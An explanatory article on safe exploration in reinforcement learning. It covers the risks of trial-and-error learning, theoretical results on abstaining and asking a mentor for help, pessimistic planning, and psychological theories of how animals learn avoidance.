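# Safe exploration: how agents learn to avoid unsafe actions they have not tried

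## What is safe exploration, and why is trial and error not enough?

Safe exploration is the problem of how an agent can learn from experience without causing serious harm while it learns. An agent is anything that acts and learns from the results, such as a rat, a child, or a program that steers a robot. Exploration means taking an action whose result is uncertain in order to learn from it. Usually a bad result does no lasting damage and the agent does better next time. But trial and error is not enough when the result could be a catastrophe, a harm that no later good conduct can repair, because the agent would learn to avoid it only after causing it. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that deals with learning by trial and error, but animals and people face the same problem.

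### How a reinforcement learner works

Suppose a robot delivers parcels in an office building with an open stairwell. Its *state* is what it can tell about its situation, such as its position, its battery level and whether it is carrying a parcel. At each step it picks an *action* (drive forward, turn left, wait), then enters a new state and receives a *reward*, a number that scores what just happened. Here the reward is 10 for a delivery, −100 for a fall down the stairs and 0 for everything else. The robot's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. An *episode* is one run from start to finish. In this example, it starts when the robot collects a parcel and ends when the robot delivers it or falls, and then everything resets.

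The robot's aim is a high *return*, which is the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the *discount factor*. With γ = 0.9, a delivery on the fourth step from now adds 10 × 0.9³, or about 7.3, to the return. Discounting shrinks harms in the same way. A fall on the twenty-first step subtracts 100 × 0.9²⁰, or about 12, which is only slightly more than the 10 that an immediate delivery adds.

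The robot doesn't know these returns in advance, so it keeps a *value estimate* for each action in each state, which is its guess at the return that will follow. The difference between the outcome and the estimate is the *prediction error*, and the robot shifts its estimate by some fraction of that error. If the estimate was 5, the outcome was 8 and the fraction is a tenth, the new estimate is 5.3. The simplest kind of learner keeps its estimates in a table with one entry per state and action, and the entry for an action the robot has never taken stays at the initial value the designers chose, often zero. If every entry starts at zero, a robot that has tried neither action gives driving into the stairwell the same value as driving down an empty corridor.

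At every step the robot can *exploit*, by taking the action with the highest estimate, or *explore*, by trying another to see what happens. A robot that only exploited would stick to the first route that worked and never find the shortcut past the kitchen, so it has to explore at least some of the time.

### What random exploration costs

The best-known rule is *epsilon-greedy*. With a small probability ε the robot picks an action at random, and otherwise it takes the one that looks best. Suppose ε is 10% and the robot always has ten actions to choose from, one of which sends it down the stairs. Suppose also that this fatal action never looks best, which is a generous assumption. The risk per step is then 10% of 10%, or 1%. The robot's chance of surviving 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37%, and its chance of surviving 500 is below 1%.

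Lowering ε makes random actions less frequent, but each one still carries a one-in-ten risk. At ε = 1%, the robot has a 90% chance of surviving 100 steps, but over 1,000 steps the chance is back to 37%. It also explores ten times more slowly, so it takes the same risk for each thing it learns, spread over more steps.

A larger penalty for falling would not prevent the first fall. If the designers raised the penalty from a hundred to a million, the table entry for the stairwell would still be zero until the robot fell, because only a fall adds the penalty to the robot's estimates.

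Some cleverer exploration methods are more dangerous. One family uses optimism under uncertainty, which means treating the unknown as if it were as good as the evidence allows. R-max, for example, assigns the highest possible reward to any action the agent doesn't yet know well. This is an efficient way to search a maze, but in the office building it sends the robot towards the stairs on purpose, because the robot hasn't been down there yet. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) criticised both epsilon-greedy and R-max for exploring without trying to avoid danger. They added that exploration which follows a coherent plan over many steps could do more harm than random moves. A robot moving at random may well turn away from the stairs after a step towards them, whereas one with a plan to find out what is at the bottom will keep going.

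Researchers adopted trial-and-error methods largely because they work in the settings where they were first tried. In a video game or a simulator, a fall ends the episode and the next one begins with an intact robot. The mathematical guarantees depend on a similar assumption, called ergodicity, that from any state some policy eventually leads to any other state. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) described this as a world where any mistake can eventually be forgiven. They objected that researchers present the assumption as a harmless technicality, when most physical systems would break long before they had explored much. They contrasted this with a beginner learning to fly a model helicopter, who lifts it barely off the ground, puts it down again, and for a long time stays low enough to land safely if the motor is cut.

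### Reward, punishment and avoidance

Psychologists describe learning from consequences in more detail than a single reward number allows. They classify each consequence by whether it makes the action more or less common and whether it adds or removes something.

| | The action becomes more common | The action becomes rarer |
|---|---|---|
| **Something arrives** | Positive reinforcement: a rat presses a lever and gets food | Positive punishment: a rat steps off a platform and gets a shock |
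| **Something goes away or fails to come** | Negative reinforcement: a rat runs to the other half of its box, and a shock stops or never comes | Negative punishment: a child hits a playmate and loses a toy |

People often confuse "negative reinforcement" with punishment. Negative reinforcement makes an action more common because the action removes or prevents something bad, while punishment makes an action rarer because something bad follows it. The −100 for falling downstairs is a punishment, even though the number is negative.

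Two kinds of avoidance follow from the table. In *active avoidance*, the animal prevents harm by doing something, as when the rat crosses the box before the shock is due. In *passive avoidance*, it prevents harm by not doing something, as when it stays on the platform. For the robot, braking on a slope that leads to the stairs is active avoidance, and never turning into the stairwell is passive avoidance. It is puzzling that a shock that never arrives should reinforce active avoidance, and two-factor theory is an attempt to explain this through learned fear.

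In the standard laboratory procedures for studying avoidance, an animal gets shocked before it learns to avoid the shock. A rat on a platform steps down and is shocked, and a rat in a two-sided box takes several shocks before it starts crossing to the other side in time. Experimenters can use a shock that does no lasting damage, but a robot that learns to avoid a stairwell by falling down it has no similarly mild fall to learn from.

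### Where the name comes from

Engineers were using the phrase "safe exploration" by 2008, when Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues studied gas turbine control in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*. A turbine produces more power with more fuel, but at high output the combustion chamber begins to hum, and heavy humming can damage it. In their simplified simulation, trial and error also fails because harm can come several steps after the action that made it inevitable.

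In the simulation, fuel runs from 0 to 1 and the controller can change it by only 0.05 per step, while the humming (apart from a small minimum) is multiplied at each step by twice the fuel level. Any reward below −1 counts as fatal. With fuel at 0.95 and humming at 2, the reward is about 3.5, nearly the best the system can give, so a learner that judged its safety by its latest reward would think it was safe. But even if the controller cuts fuel as fast as it can, the humming climbs to 3.6, then 6.1, then 9.8, and on the third step the reward falls to about −1.15. No other sequence of controls does better. Hans and colleagues called such states supercritical, meaning that no policy starting from them can guarantee avoiding a fatal event, as when a robot is rolling towards the stairs too fast to brake.

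García and Fernández (2012), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, used the term "safe exploration" for a method they tested on automatic parking, pole balancing, helicopter hovering and business management. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2015) divided existing work into methods that change what the agent maximises, for instance by weighing the worst outcome more heavily than the average, and methods that keep the goal but change how the agent explores.

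The phrase "safe exploration" reached a wider public through *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, in which Amodei and colleagues listed it as one of five practical problems about accidents in machine learning. Their running example was an office-cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. They didn't present the problem as new, and thought it was arguably the most studied of the five. The list became standard enough that the guide *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) used it to summarize the problems in the field and called the paper a landmark.

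### Three meanings of "safe"

The survey's definition of safe reinforcement learning asks for reasonable performance or respect for safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". That "and/or" covers three quite different demands:

- **Few harms during learning.** The robot may scrape some door frames in its first week, as long as the total stays under a limit.
- **No harm during learning.** The robot never goes down the stairs, not even once, from the first day on.
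- **A safe policy at the end.** The robot that finally goes to work stays out of the stairwell, and how many falls it took to get there doesn't matter.

The last of these standards is good enough if all the falls happened in a simulator, but not if they happened in the building. A limit on total harm suits scrapes, which add up, much better than falls down the stairs, because even one such fall is unacceptable.

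An algorithm can meet different safety requirements at different stages, so a claim of safety is easy to misread. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has "zero constraint violation" in its subtitle, but its theorem guarantees this only from the exploration phase onward. Before that, the algorithm runs an estimation phase to gather data about what is safe. Each policy it tries in this phase may exceed the safety limit by up to d, so the total violation over t trial runs is at most d × t. After that, every exploratory policy has zero violation, as does the policy the algorithm finally returns. This is a good trade-off if exceeding the limit means a dented bumper, but if it means falling down the stairwell, the robot may be destroyed before the exploration phase begins.

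Even a guarantee of "no harm during learning" nearly always holds only with some probability. Moldovan and Abbeel explained that there is almost always a tiny chance of an unlucky run of events that breaks the system, so demanding certainty would rule out nearly every policy. They instead required that the robot be able to get home with at least a chosen probability whenever somebody ends the experiment and recalls it. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) likewise proved that their method stays safe throughout learning with high probability, under certain regularity conditions, and they ran it in simulation and on real robots. They still described safe exploration as a fundamental challenge that keeps reinforcement learning out of many real-world uses.

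### Where knowledge of an untried danger can come from

If the robot explores at random, it learns that the stairwell is dangerous only after somebody or something falls. García and Fernández concluded in their survey that an agent in a high-risk environment can't completely avoid bad situations without some external knowledge, meaning knowledge that doesn't come from its own interaction with that environment. A mathematical proof supports this. Yet animals, people and some machines do avoid dangerous actions they have never taken, so they must get the information in some other way.

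There are several ways an agent might avoid a danger it has never experienced. It may have a bias built in by evolution or a designer, such as a reluctance to approach sharp drops. The new danger may resemble something it already knows, as a loading dock resembles a stairwell. Other people may have had the experience and passed on what they learned. Amodei and colleagues remarked that somebody who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about them, and that it takes very little prior knowledge to see which is safer. The agent may have a model of the world accurate enough to predict that a wheeled machine will tumble down a staircase. It may have a fallback, an action or policy that it knows is safe and can always use. This doesn't reveal where the dangers are, but it reduces the harm from not knowing. Or the agent may be able to ask a mentor who knows a safe action.

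Each of these methods has limits. A designer can forbid the stairwell, and Amodei and colleagues thought such hard-coded rules work well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all. But they doubted that anyone could write the full list for an agent that runs a power grid. Initial knowledge can also be incomplete. García and Fernández pointed out that as an agent explores, it reaches states its starting knowledge didn't cover, where it knows no more than a beginner. A mentor could fill the gap, but a robot that asked before every unfamiliar move would need an answer every few seconds. It would have to ask only about the risky moves, which requires already having some idea of which moves are risky.

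## Can an agent find out which actions are catastrophic without trying them?

An agent cannot find this out without some extra information. Suppose the delivery robot comes to two identical doors that it has never opened. One leads to a goods lift that would permanently speed up its deliveries, and the other opens onto an empty lift shaft. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one untried action brings high reward forever, the other brings low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell them apart.

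No learner can beat guessing. Suppose the lift is on the left in building A and on the right in building B, and let p be the probability that the robot opens the left door. However much computing power the robot has, p is the same in both buildings, because its observations are the same until it opens a door. The robot therefore reaches the lift with probability p in building A and 1 − p in building B. These add up to 1, so in at least one building its chance is a half or less. The robot can stay intact by leaving both doors shut, but then it never reaches the lift.

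An agent with prior beliefs about which buildings are common would have a reason to choose, but its choice would only be as good as those beliefs. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that this is true even of priors that give some weight to every computable world. For any policy that is best under one such prior, there is a second such prior that puts nearly all its weight on a world where the policy's first action leads to hell and any other leads to heaven. Under the second prior, the policy scores close to the minimum. A prior can even make doing nothing nearly optimal.

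So every positive result in this area rests on some added assumption, and much depends on whether a real robot could meet it.

### Regret, and the assumption that mistakes can be made good

Researchers usually measure a learner by its *regret*, which is the reward the best policy would have collected minus the reward the agent did. Suppose the best policy earns 1 per step. A learner whose regret grows like the square root of the number of steps loses about 100 over 10,000 steps and about 1,000 over a million, so its average loss per step falls from 1% to 0.1%. Regret like this is *sublinear*, meaning it grows more slowly than time. *Linear* regret grows in proportion to time, so the average loss per step stays the same.

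*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a small example where linear regret is unavoidable. In one environment, action a gives a reward of 1 at every step, while action b leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever, whatever the agent does next. In the other environment, the two actions are swapped. An agent that chooses wrongly at the start of 10,000 steps loses nearly 10,000 in reward, and no algorithm can rule this out in both environments.

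The many sublinear regret guarantees in the literature exclude the example by assumption. Some theorists limit how bad a reward can be, so that no single action can lose more than a fixed amount. Others rely on resets between episodes or on ergodicity. A less obvious method is to compare the agent with the best policy *from the agent's present position*. A robot at the bottom of the lift shaft then accumulates no further regret, since all its actions are equally useless. Kosoy pointed out that if such guarantees cover enough environments, the algorithms that satisfy them eventually enter every trap they encounter.

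### What a limit on the slope is worth

Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studied an agent that can get hurt and can't ask for help. At each step it sees an input, a list of n numbers that describes its situation, and either *commits*, which means following a policy trained beforehand, or *abstains*, which means doing nothing. The reward for abstaining is always 0. The reward for committing is at most 1 but has no lower limit, because a single action can do enormous harm but seldom does enormous good. The agent sees a noisy reward when it commits and learns nothing when it abstains.

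At one point, the origin, the input is familiar and committing to the trained policy is beneficial. An input's distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar it is. To connect what the agent knows with what it doesn't, Liaw and Plaut assumed that results change by at most a known amount L per unit of distance between situations (the *Lipschitz assumption*).

|reward at x − reward at y| ≤ L × (distance from x to y)

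Suppose the robot has driven down a certain ramp and earned a reward of 1, and suppose L is 2. A slightly different ramp at a distance of 0.4 can be worse by at most 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so it must pay at least 0.2. The robot can commit there without ever having tried it. A ramp at a distance of 0.6 could be worse by 1.2, which would make its reward −0.2. It might equally well be a perfectly good ramp, but the robot has no proof, and the proof runs out at 0.5. (A safe trial at 0.4 can then vouch for points somewhat farther out, which is the idea behind safe-set expansion.)

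### Too little caution, and too little to go on

Liaw and Plaut proved that an agent which always commits on its first step can have infinite expected regret. Let the reward fall as steeply as the assumption permits, so that committing at distance d pays 1 − L × d, and take L = 1. Committing then costs d − 1 more than abstaining. Now let the first input lie at distance 2 with probability 1/2, at distance 4 with probability 1/4, at distance 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. The average distance is

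2 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/4 + 8 × 1/8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which is infinite, and so is the average cost of that first commit. This is true even though half the time the distance is only 2. Abstaining for a fixed number of steps first makes no difference, and neither does committing with some fixed probability instead of always. The infinite average does matter, though. If the average distance is finite, one blind commit costs at most L times that average in expectation, which may be dreadful but isn't infinite.

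Caution also has limits. Suppose the run lasts T steps and every input lies at distance T from the origin. A coin toss decides between a kind world, where committing gives a reward of 1 everywhere, and a harsh one, where it gives 1 − L × d, with d the input's distance from the origin. Both worlds satisfy the Lipschitz assumption and give the same reward at the origin. With L = 2 and T = 1,000, committing in the harsh world gives a reward of −1,999.

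If the agent ever commits, it first does so with no evidence about the coin, so half the time it loses 1,999, for an average regret of at least 999.5. If it never commits, half the time it passes up 1,000 steps at a reward of 1, for an average regret of 500. Both figures grow in proportion to T, so no algorithm can have sublinear regret. This is Heaven or Hell with a third option added, and Liaw and Plaut concluded that an agent in this position must abstain every time.

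### The trusted region

Most agents will meet both familiar and strange inputs. Liaw and Plaut designed an algorithm for such agents that draws a *trusted region* around the origin and always abstains outside it. The region's radius is the natural logarithm of T, which is about 13.8 for a million steps. The algorithm cuts the region into small boxes and keeps a running average of the reward in each. It commits in a box until the average is below zero even with one margin added for noise and another for variation within the box. This is evidence that committing there is harmful, so the algorithm abstains in that box from then on.

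Inside the region, then, the agent acts without waiting for proof of safety, like the proof for the ramp at 0.4, and stops only when it has proof of harm. The limited radius keeps the damage down. With L = 2 and a million steps, the Lipschitz assumption limits the worst single loss to about 28, which the agent has plenty of time to make up for. That is acceptable if 28 represents a dented bumper. The algorithm will still run the experiment if 28 represents an injured person, because it is designed to keep harms few during learning and doesn't guarantee that there will be none.

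Leaving out factors for L and the noise, the expected regret is at most of the order of

T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × (share of inputs outside the trusted region)

This is sublinear for any fixed distribution of inputs, but the exponent rises with the number of dimensions n, from 2/3 in one dimension to 11/12 in ten. If one ignores the logarithms, cutting the average loss per step to a tenth takes a thousand times as many steps in one dimension and a trillion times as many in ten. This is because the agent learns about each box separately, and halving the boxes' sides doubles their number in one dimension but multiplies it by 1,024 in ten. If a robot used a camera image to describe its situation, the input would have thousands of dimensions.

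The second term is the reward lost by abstaining. If the share of inputs beyond distance r shrinks only as 1/r, the agent still abstains on about 7% of steps in a run of a million, and on nearly 4% in a run of a trillion.

Liaw and Plaut acknowledged further limits. The agent must know L. Its inputs must be independent draws from one distribution, so the world can't change over time and the robot's own moves can't affect what it meets next. Errors in the model are irreparable only for a fixed T, because an agent that runs for long enough can recover from any finite loss, whereas a robot can't recover from a fall down a lift shaft by running for longer.

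### How often an agent must ask

A robot that could ask the caretaker about the two doors would have no problem, provided it knew that this was a moment to ask. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied how much asking it takes. In their model the payoff of an action is the chance of getting through that step without catastrophe, given that none has happened so far. The agent's score is the product of its payoffs over all T steps,

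μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

which is its chance of getting through the whole run. An average would hide how small risks build up over a long run. To have a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 steps, a robot must keep the risk per step down to about 1 in 100,000. So Plaut and colleagues set a harder target than sublinear regret. They defined regret as the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's, and they wanted the total to approach zero as runs get longer.

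The agent never sees its payoffs. A robot that crosses a wet floor finds out that it didn't slip, but not how likely it was to slip. The agent learns only from the actions the mentor takes when the agent asks for help. To let the agent use what it learns in new situations, Plaut and colleagues assumed *local generalization*, which is related to the Lipschitz assumption. Under local generalization, if the agent copies what the mentor did in a similar situation, the extra risk is at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.

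They proved that even with this assumption, an agent must in general keep asking at a steady rate or face almost certain catastrophe. The proof represents each situation as a number between 0 and 1 and divides that range into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and the other carries a small risk that is greatest in the middle and zero at the edges. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the perfectly safe action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization, so the agent can't use an answer from one section to tell which action is safe in the neighbouring ones.

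With a million steps, 10,000 sections and L = 1, an agent that asks 1,000 questions leaves at least 9,000 sections without one. It has to guess in those, and if it guesses wrong in half of them, it takes the risky action on about 450,000 steps. Each wrong step carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, but together they cut the agent's chance of survival to about 1 in 77,000, while a mentor in the same world survives for certain. Asking 10,000 questions would solve this case, but the agent would then fail in a world with more sections. This example depends on having the right number of sections. If there were as many sections as steps, each mistake would carry so little risk that the agent's chance of survival would stay above 60%.

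### What changes when the mentor's policy is learnable

The agent fails in that world because the mentor's choices follow no pattern from section to section. Real mentors are usually more predictable. Suppose the robot knows that the caretaker uses any ramp below a certain steepness and refuses the rest, but doesn't know the cut-off. After asking about one moderately steep ramp, the robot knows the answer for either all gentler ramps or all steeper ones.

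The *VC dimension* of a set of policies is a standard measure of this kind of simplicity. It is the largest number of situations for which the set contains a policy that matches every possible combination of answers. For the ramp rules it is 1, because no cut-off can forbid the gentler of two ramps and allow the steeper one. In the world of many sections every combination is possible, so the VC dimension grows without limit as runs get longer.

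Plaut and colleagues proved that if the agent knows a set of policies that includes the mentor's and has finite VC dimension, its total regret and its rate of asking can both approach zero. The inputs must also not be too concentrated in a few places. If an adversary can choose every input, the set must have finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition.

Their algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight and mostly follows the policies with high weights. It lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor, which keeps mistakes rare. Before it acts, it looks for a similar situation in which the mentor took the same action, and it asks the mentor for help if none is close enough. This check limits the harm from each mistake.

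That result covers only survival, and a robot can survive without delivering any parcels. In the 2025 sequel, Plaut and colleagues added rewards, in a world where actions can't always be undone, nobody resets the agent, and there may be infinitely many states. They measured regret, the agent's shortfall in reward compared with the mentor, by running the two separately from the same starting point. If the mentor takes the lift and the agent takes the shaft, the agent loses reward at every later step. The shortfall has two parts: the agent may be in worse states than the mentor would have reached, and it may act worse than the mentor would in the states it does reach. Plaut and colleagues showed that an algorithm that reliably avoids catastrophe keeps both parts small. They believe this may be the first formal proof that an agent can earn high reward and gradually stop needing help in an unknown,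 high-stakes world without resets.

The bound on the number of questions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions. The paper describes this as only barely sublinear when n is large. Leaving out constants, the bound over a million steps is about 32,000 questions in one dimension and about 530,000 in ten, which is more than one question for every two steps.

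### Planning for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that doesn't need a measure of distance. The agent has many world-models, each a complete hypothesis about how the world responds to its actions, and it updates their probabilities as it learns. At each step, it selects models from the most probable down until their combined probability reaches a set threshold β, such as 95%. It then picks the policy with the best worst-case result across those models.

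Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter let it hand a step over to a mentor. At each step, the agent randomly samples a world-model and a model of the mentor from its beliefs, and uses them to calculate how well the mentor would do. The mentor acts if that value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if every option has a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of handing over falls to zero.

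Their main safety result is that if β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, even if nobody has told it that the event is bad. The proof uses an alternative model that behaves exactly like the real world until the event happens, then gives zero reward for ever. Until the event happens, the agent's observations cannot distinguish the two, so the alternative model keeps a fixed fraction of the real world's probability. If β is high enough, this model stays among those the agent considers. Any plan that causes the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks another plan or calls the mentor.

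How high β must be depends on the twin's initial probability, because the chance of failure is at most (1 − β) divided by that probability. If the initial probability is 0.001, β = 0.99999 limits the chance of failure to 1%. With β = 0.95 the formula gives 50, which is no limit because a probability can't exceed 1. Some practice under the mentor's control can help, because it raises the probability of the true model before the agent takes over.

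The guarantee covers only the first occurrence of an event, so if the mentor causes it once, the theorem doesn't rule out the agent repeating it. The guarantee also discourages unprecedented good events as much as bad ones. The agent can still improve on the mentor in familiar ways. For example, if the mentor chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin and one earns twice the reward, the agent learns to favour that one. But Cohen and Hutter had no practical algorithm except for very simple sets of models, and they assumed that the true world is among the models the agent considers.

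Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, tried to relax that last assumption. Their agent can hold a set of possibilities without assigning them probabilities, and it maximises its expected reward under the worst of them. In their test, it had lower worst-case regret than ordinary learners. So far it handles only choices with a short list of outcomes, where no action changes the agent's later situation.

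Kosoy's own solution to traps, *delegative reinforcement learning*, lets an agent hand any step to an advisor. The advisor must never enter a trap and must take the best action at least a small fraction of the time. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about both the world and the advisor. It picks one at random, favoring those it considers more likely, follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a while, then picks again. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor would sometimes take that action under every hypothesis it hasn't ruled out. If so, the action can't be a trap, because the advisor never enters one. Otherwise, the agent delegates.

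Unlike the agents of Plaut and colleagues, this agent can approach the best possible policy even if its advisor is mediocre. In a building without traps, an advisor who moved at random would be good enough. For an agent that looks about 10,000 steps ahead, Kosoy's bounds give a regret on the order of 1,000 and only on the order of 10 delegations to the advisor, ignoring constants that grow quickly with the number of hypotheses. The bounds require a finite number of hypotheses, states and actions, so they don't cover an agent that meets a situation missing from its list.

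### Do the assumptions hold?

Abstention works only where engineers have made sure there is a safe state to stop in. A parked delivery robot is fairly safe, unless it is blocking a fire exit. A car in the fast lane or a surgical robot halfway through an incision can't simply stop. In the turbine simulation of Hans and colleagues, doing nothing can itself cause the catastrophe, because leaving the fuel at a high setting lets the humming grow until it is fatal.

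Even with a perfect fallback, limiting losses also limits how much an agent can explore. Suppose an agent sees only the results of its own actions and never falls more than a constant amount behind one fixed safe action. According to *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026), it then has linear regret against the other actions in the worst case. Roughly speaking, the agent can run only so many experiments before it uses up its fixed allowance for losses.

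The mentor has to be competent, because the guarantees of Plaut and colleagues are relative to the mentor. An agent with a reckless mentor may be just as reckless and still have no regret. They suggested that if no mentor is nearly always safe in some high-stakes use, it may be better to abandon that use. Cohen and Hutter noted a weakness in having a human mentor watch the agent and block its actions. People may never stumble into a complicated sequence of actions that ends in disaster, yet fail to recognise one when an agent begins it. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) offers a method for fallible experts, in which the learner works out whose answers are worth requesting and how to correct them. But its guarantee counts the errors the learner makes while it is still learning the corrections, so the method suits settings where people can tolerate those errors.

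The mentor also has to be available when the agent needs help. A caretaker who can advise one robot probably can't advise a thousand, and advice is useless if it arrives after the robot has rolled into the stairwell. Liaw and Plaut cited the growing number of AI systems as a reason to study agents that manage without a mentor.

The similarity assumption is the hardest to check. In the ramp example, suppose the robot believes the slope limit is 2 but it is actually 3. The ramp at 0.4, which the robot has "proved" safe, could then have a reward of −0.2. Sudden drops in reward are a bigger problem. If the reward falls from 0 to −100 within the last centimetre before the stairs, L must be at least 10,000 per metre, and a reward of 1 at one spot shows only that points within a tenth of a millimetre are safe. The robot would do better to describe its situation by sensor readings of the floor ahead,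 so that it can tell a spot beside the stairs from one in the corridor.

Plaut and colleagues made the same point with X-rays. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good description would have to treat the two as very different. Their agent must measure exactly how far a new situation is from those it has asked about, though it doesn't need the full description or even the value of L. They compared this ability to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. They also noted that their model leaves out what can be learned from bad experiences that stop short of catastrophe. For example, someone who survives serious food poisoning may be more careful about food afterwards.

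## What teaches an animal to avoid a harm that then never comes?

If a rat runs to the other half of its box after a shock has started, the end of the pain reinforces the running. Psychologists call this *escape*. In *avoidance*, the rat runs before the shock is due, so there is no pain to end, and no food arrives either. The only thing left that could reinforce the running is the absence of a shock, but a rat asleep in its home cage also goes without shocks all day and learns nothing from it. Lloyd and Dayan (2016), in *Safety out of control*, called this perhaps the most venerable puzzle about how animals learn from harm.

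### Reflexes and fear

The oldest answer is that avoidance is a reflex and needs no reinforcement. The Russian physiologist Vladimir Bekhterev gave a dog a signal and then a shock, and after some repetitions the dog flexed its leg at the signal. This looked like the conditioned reflex of Pavlov's dogs, which salivated at the sound of a metronome that used to come before food. But *Avoidance learning* (Krypotos, Effting and colleagues, 2015) points out that Pavlov's dogs got their food whether they salivated or not, whereas a dog that flexed its leg in time cancelled the shock. Conditioned reflexes fade when the signal keeps coming without whatever used to follow it, a process called *extinction*. Each time Bekhterev's dog avoided the shock, it got the signal alone, so if the movement had been only a reflex, it should have faded.

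One could say instead that the dog flexes its leg to prevent the shock. Behaviourists, who dominated psychology at the time, couldn't accept that answer. A shock that hasn't happened can't cause anything, and they distrusted explanations that relied on what a dog had in mind.

The American psychologist O. Hobart Mowrer explained avoidance by an event that does occur, a drop in fear. In his *two-factor theory*, the animal first comes to fear the warning signal through Pavlovian learning, because shocks follow it. Then the animal does something that takes it away from the signal or turns the signal off, and its fear drops. This drop comes right after the response and reinforces it, just as the end of pain reinforces escape. So for Mowrer, the rat is escaping from the tone, and the missed shock is a by-product.

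Therapists took Mowrer's theory seriously. In exposure therapy, a patient stays in a feared situation until the fear goes down. According to the theory, a patient who leaves while still frightened feels relief, which should strengthen the habit of leaving. Krypotos and colleagues reported that the evidence doesn't support this prediction, since patients improved about equally whether they ended the session with high or low fear.

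### Avoidance without fear or warning

Solomon, Kamin and Wynne (1953) trained dogs to avoid shocks by jumping a barrier when a buzzer sounded. According to Krypotos and colleagues, the dogs kept jumping long after the experimenters had turned off the shock device for good. If fear drives avoidance, the dogs should have stopped, because hearing the buzzer repeatedly without a shock normally extinguishes fear.

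That experiment did not show how frightened the dogs still were, but Kamin, Brimer and Black (1963) measured fear separately in rats. The rats learned to press a lever for food, and then learned to avoid shocks in a different box until they had succeeded 1, 3, 9 or 27 times in a row. The experimenters then returned them to the food lever and presented the warning signal. A frightened rat stops working for food, so the drop in pressing measured their fear. The signal disrupted pressing less after 27 successes in a row than after 9, so the rats with the most practice at avoiding were less afraid than rats with less practice. A defender of Mowrer could reply that the fear had faded without vanishing, and that a little may be enough to sustain avoidance. But later studies of rats and people found that avoidance persists even after fear has extinguished. *Safety signals reinforce instrumental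 avoidance in humans* (Fisher and Urcelay, 2024) cites these studies as evidence against a theory based on fear alone.

Mowrer's theory also requires a warning signal for the animal to escape from. Sidman (1953) introduced a kind of procedure that has no such signal. Shocks arrive at fixed intervals, and each press of a lever postpones the next one. If a press postpones the shock by 20 seconds, a rat that presses at least once every 20 seconds never gets a shock. Rats do learn to press the lever under these conditions.

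Supporters of the two-factor theory answered that the passing of time can serve as a warning. A rat that last pressed 18 seconds ago may feel different from one that has just pressed. If shocks have often followed the "18 seconds" feeling, that feeling becomes frightening, and pressing replaces it with a safer one. This is possible but very hard to test, because the experimenter can't switch the supposed signal on or off.

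Herrnstein and Hineline (1966) delivered shocks at random, which made elapsed time much less useful for predicting them. In one condition, a rat had a 30% chance of a shock every two seconds. Pressing a lever lowered the chance to 10% until the next shock, when it returned to 30%. The rats pressed even though a shock could still come two seconds later. Herrnstein and Hineline concluded that the lower rate of shocks reinforced pressing. In this example, the rate fell from an average of 9 a minute to 3. On this account, neither fear nor a signal is necessary.

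But a lower rate of shocks also means a longer wait for the next one. With a 30% chance of a shock every two seconds, the average wait is about 7 seconds, and with a 10% chance it is 20. Hineline (1970), in *Negative reinforcement without shock reduction*, separated the wait from the rate. His rats could press a lever to delay shocks, but they still got just as many. They kept pressing, so an animal can learn to avoid even when it doesn't get fewer shocks.

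The shock-rate account also has trouble explaining why the dogs kept jumping. Once the experimenters had turned off the shocks, the rate was zero whether or not a dog jumped. A dog that always jumps probably has no way of noticing this. But then it keeps jumping because of its estimate of what would happen if it stayed, and that estimate is more than a count of past shocks.

### Safety signals

In the 1930s, before Mowrer, Jerzy Konorski and Stefan Miller gave a different account of what follows a successful response. An animal that lifts its leg or presses a lever feels itself move and may hear a click. These sensations regularly come before a period without shocks, so they become *safety signals*, cues that a possible harm will not come. The animal therefore senses a result of its response even though no shock follows.

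Rescorla and LoLordo (1965) showed that animals learn which cues signal safety. Their dogs jumped a barrier when they heard a tone that used to come before shocks, and held back when they heard a different tone that had signalled no shock. Other findings are consistent with this. Animals learn to avoid shocks even when their response doesn't turn off the warning signal, which shouldn't happen if the end of the signal is what reinforces avoidance. And rats that can't avoid shocks prefer a compartment where a light comes on before each one. When the light is off, they can tell that they are safe, whereas in the other compartment a shock could come at any moment.

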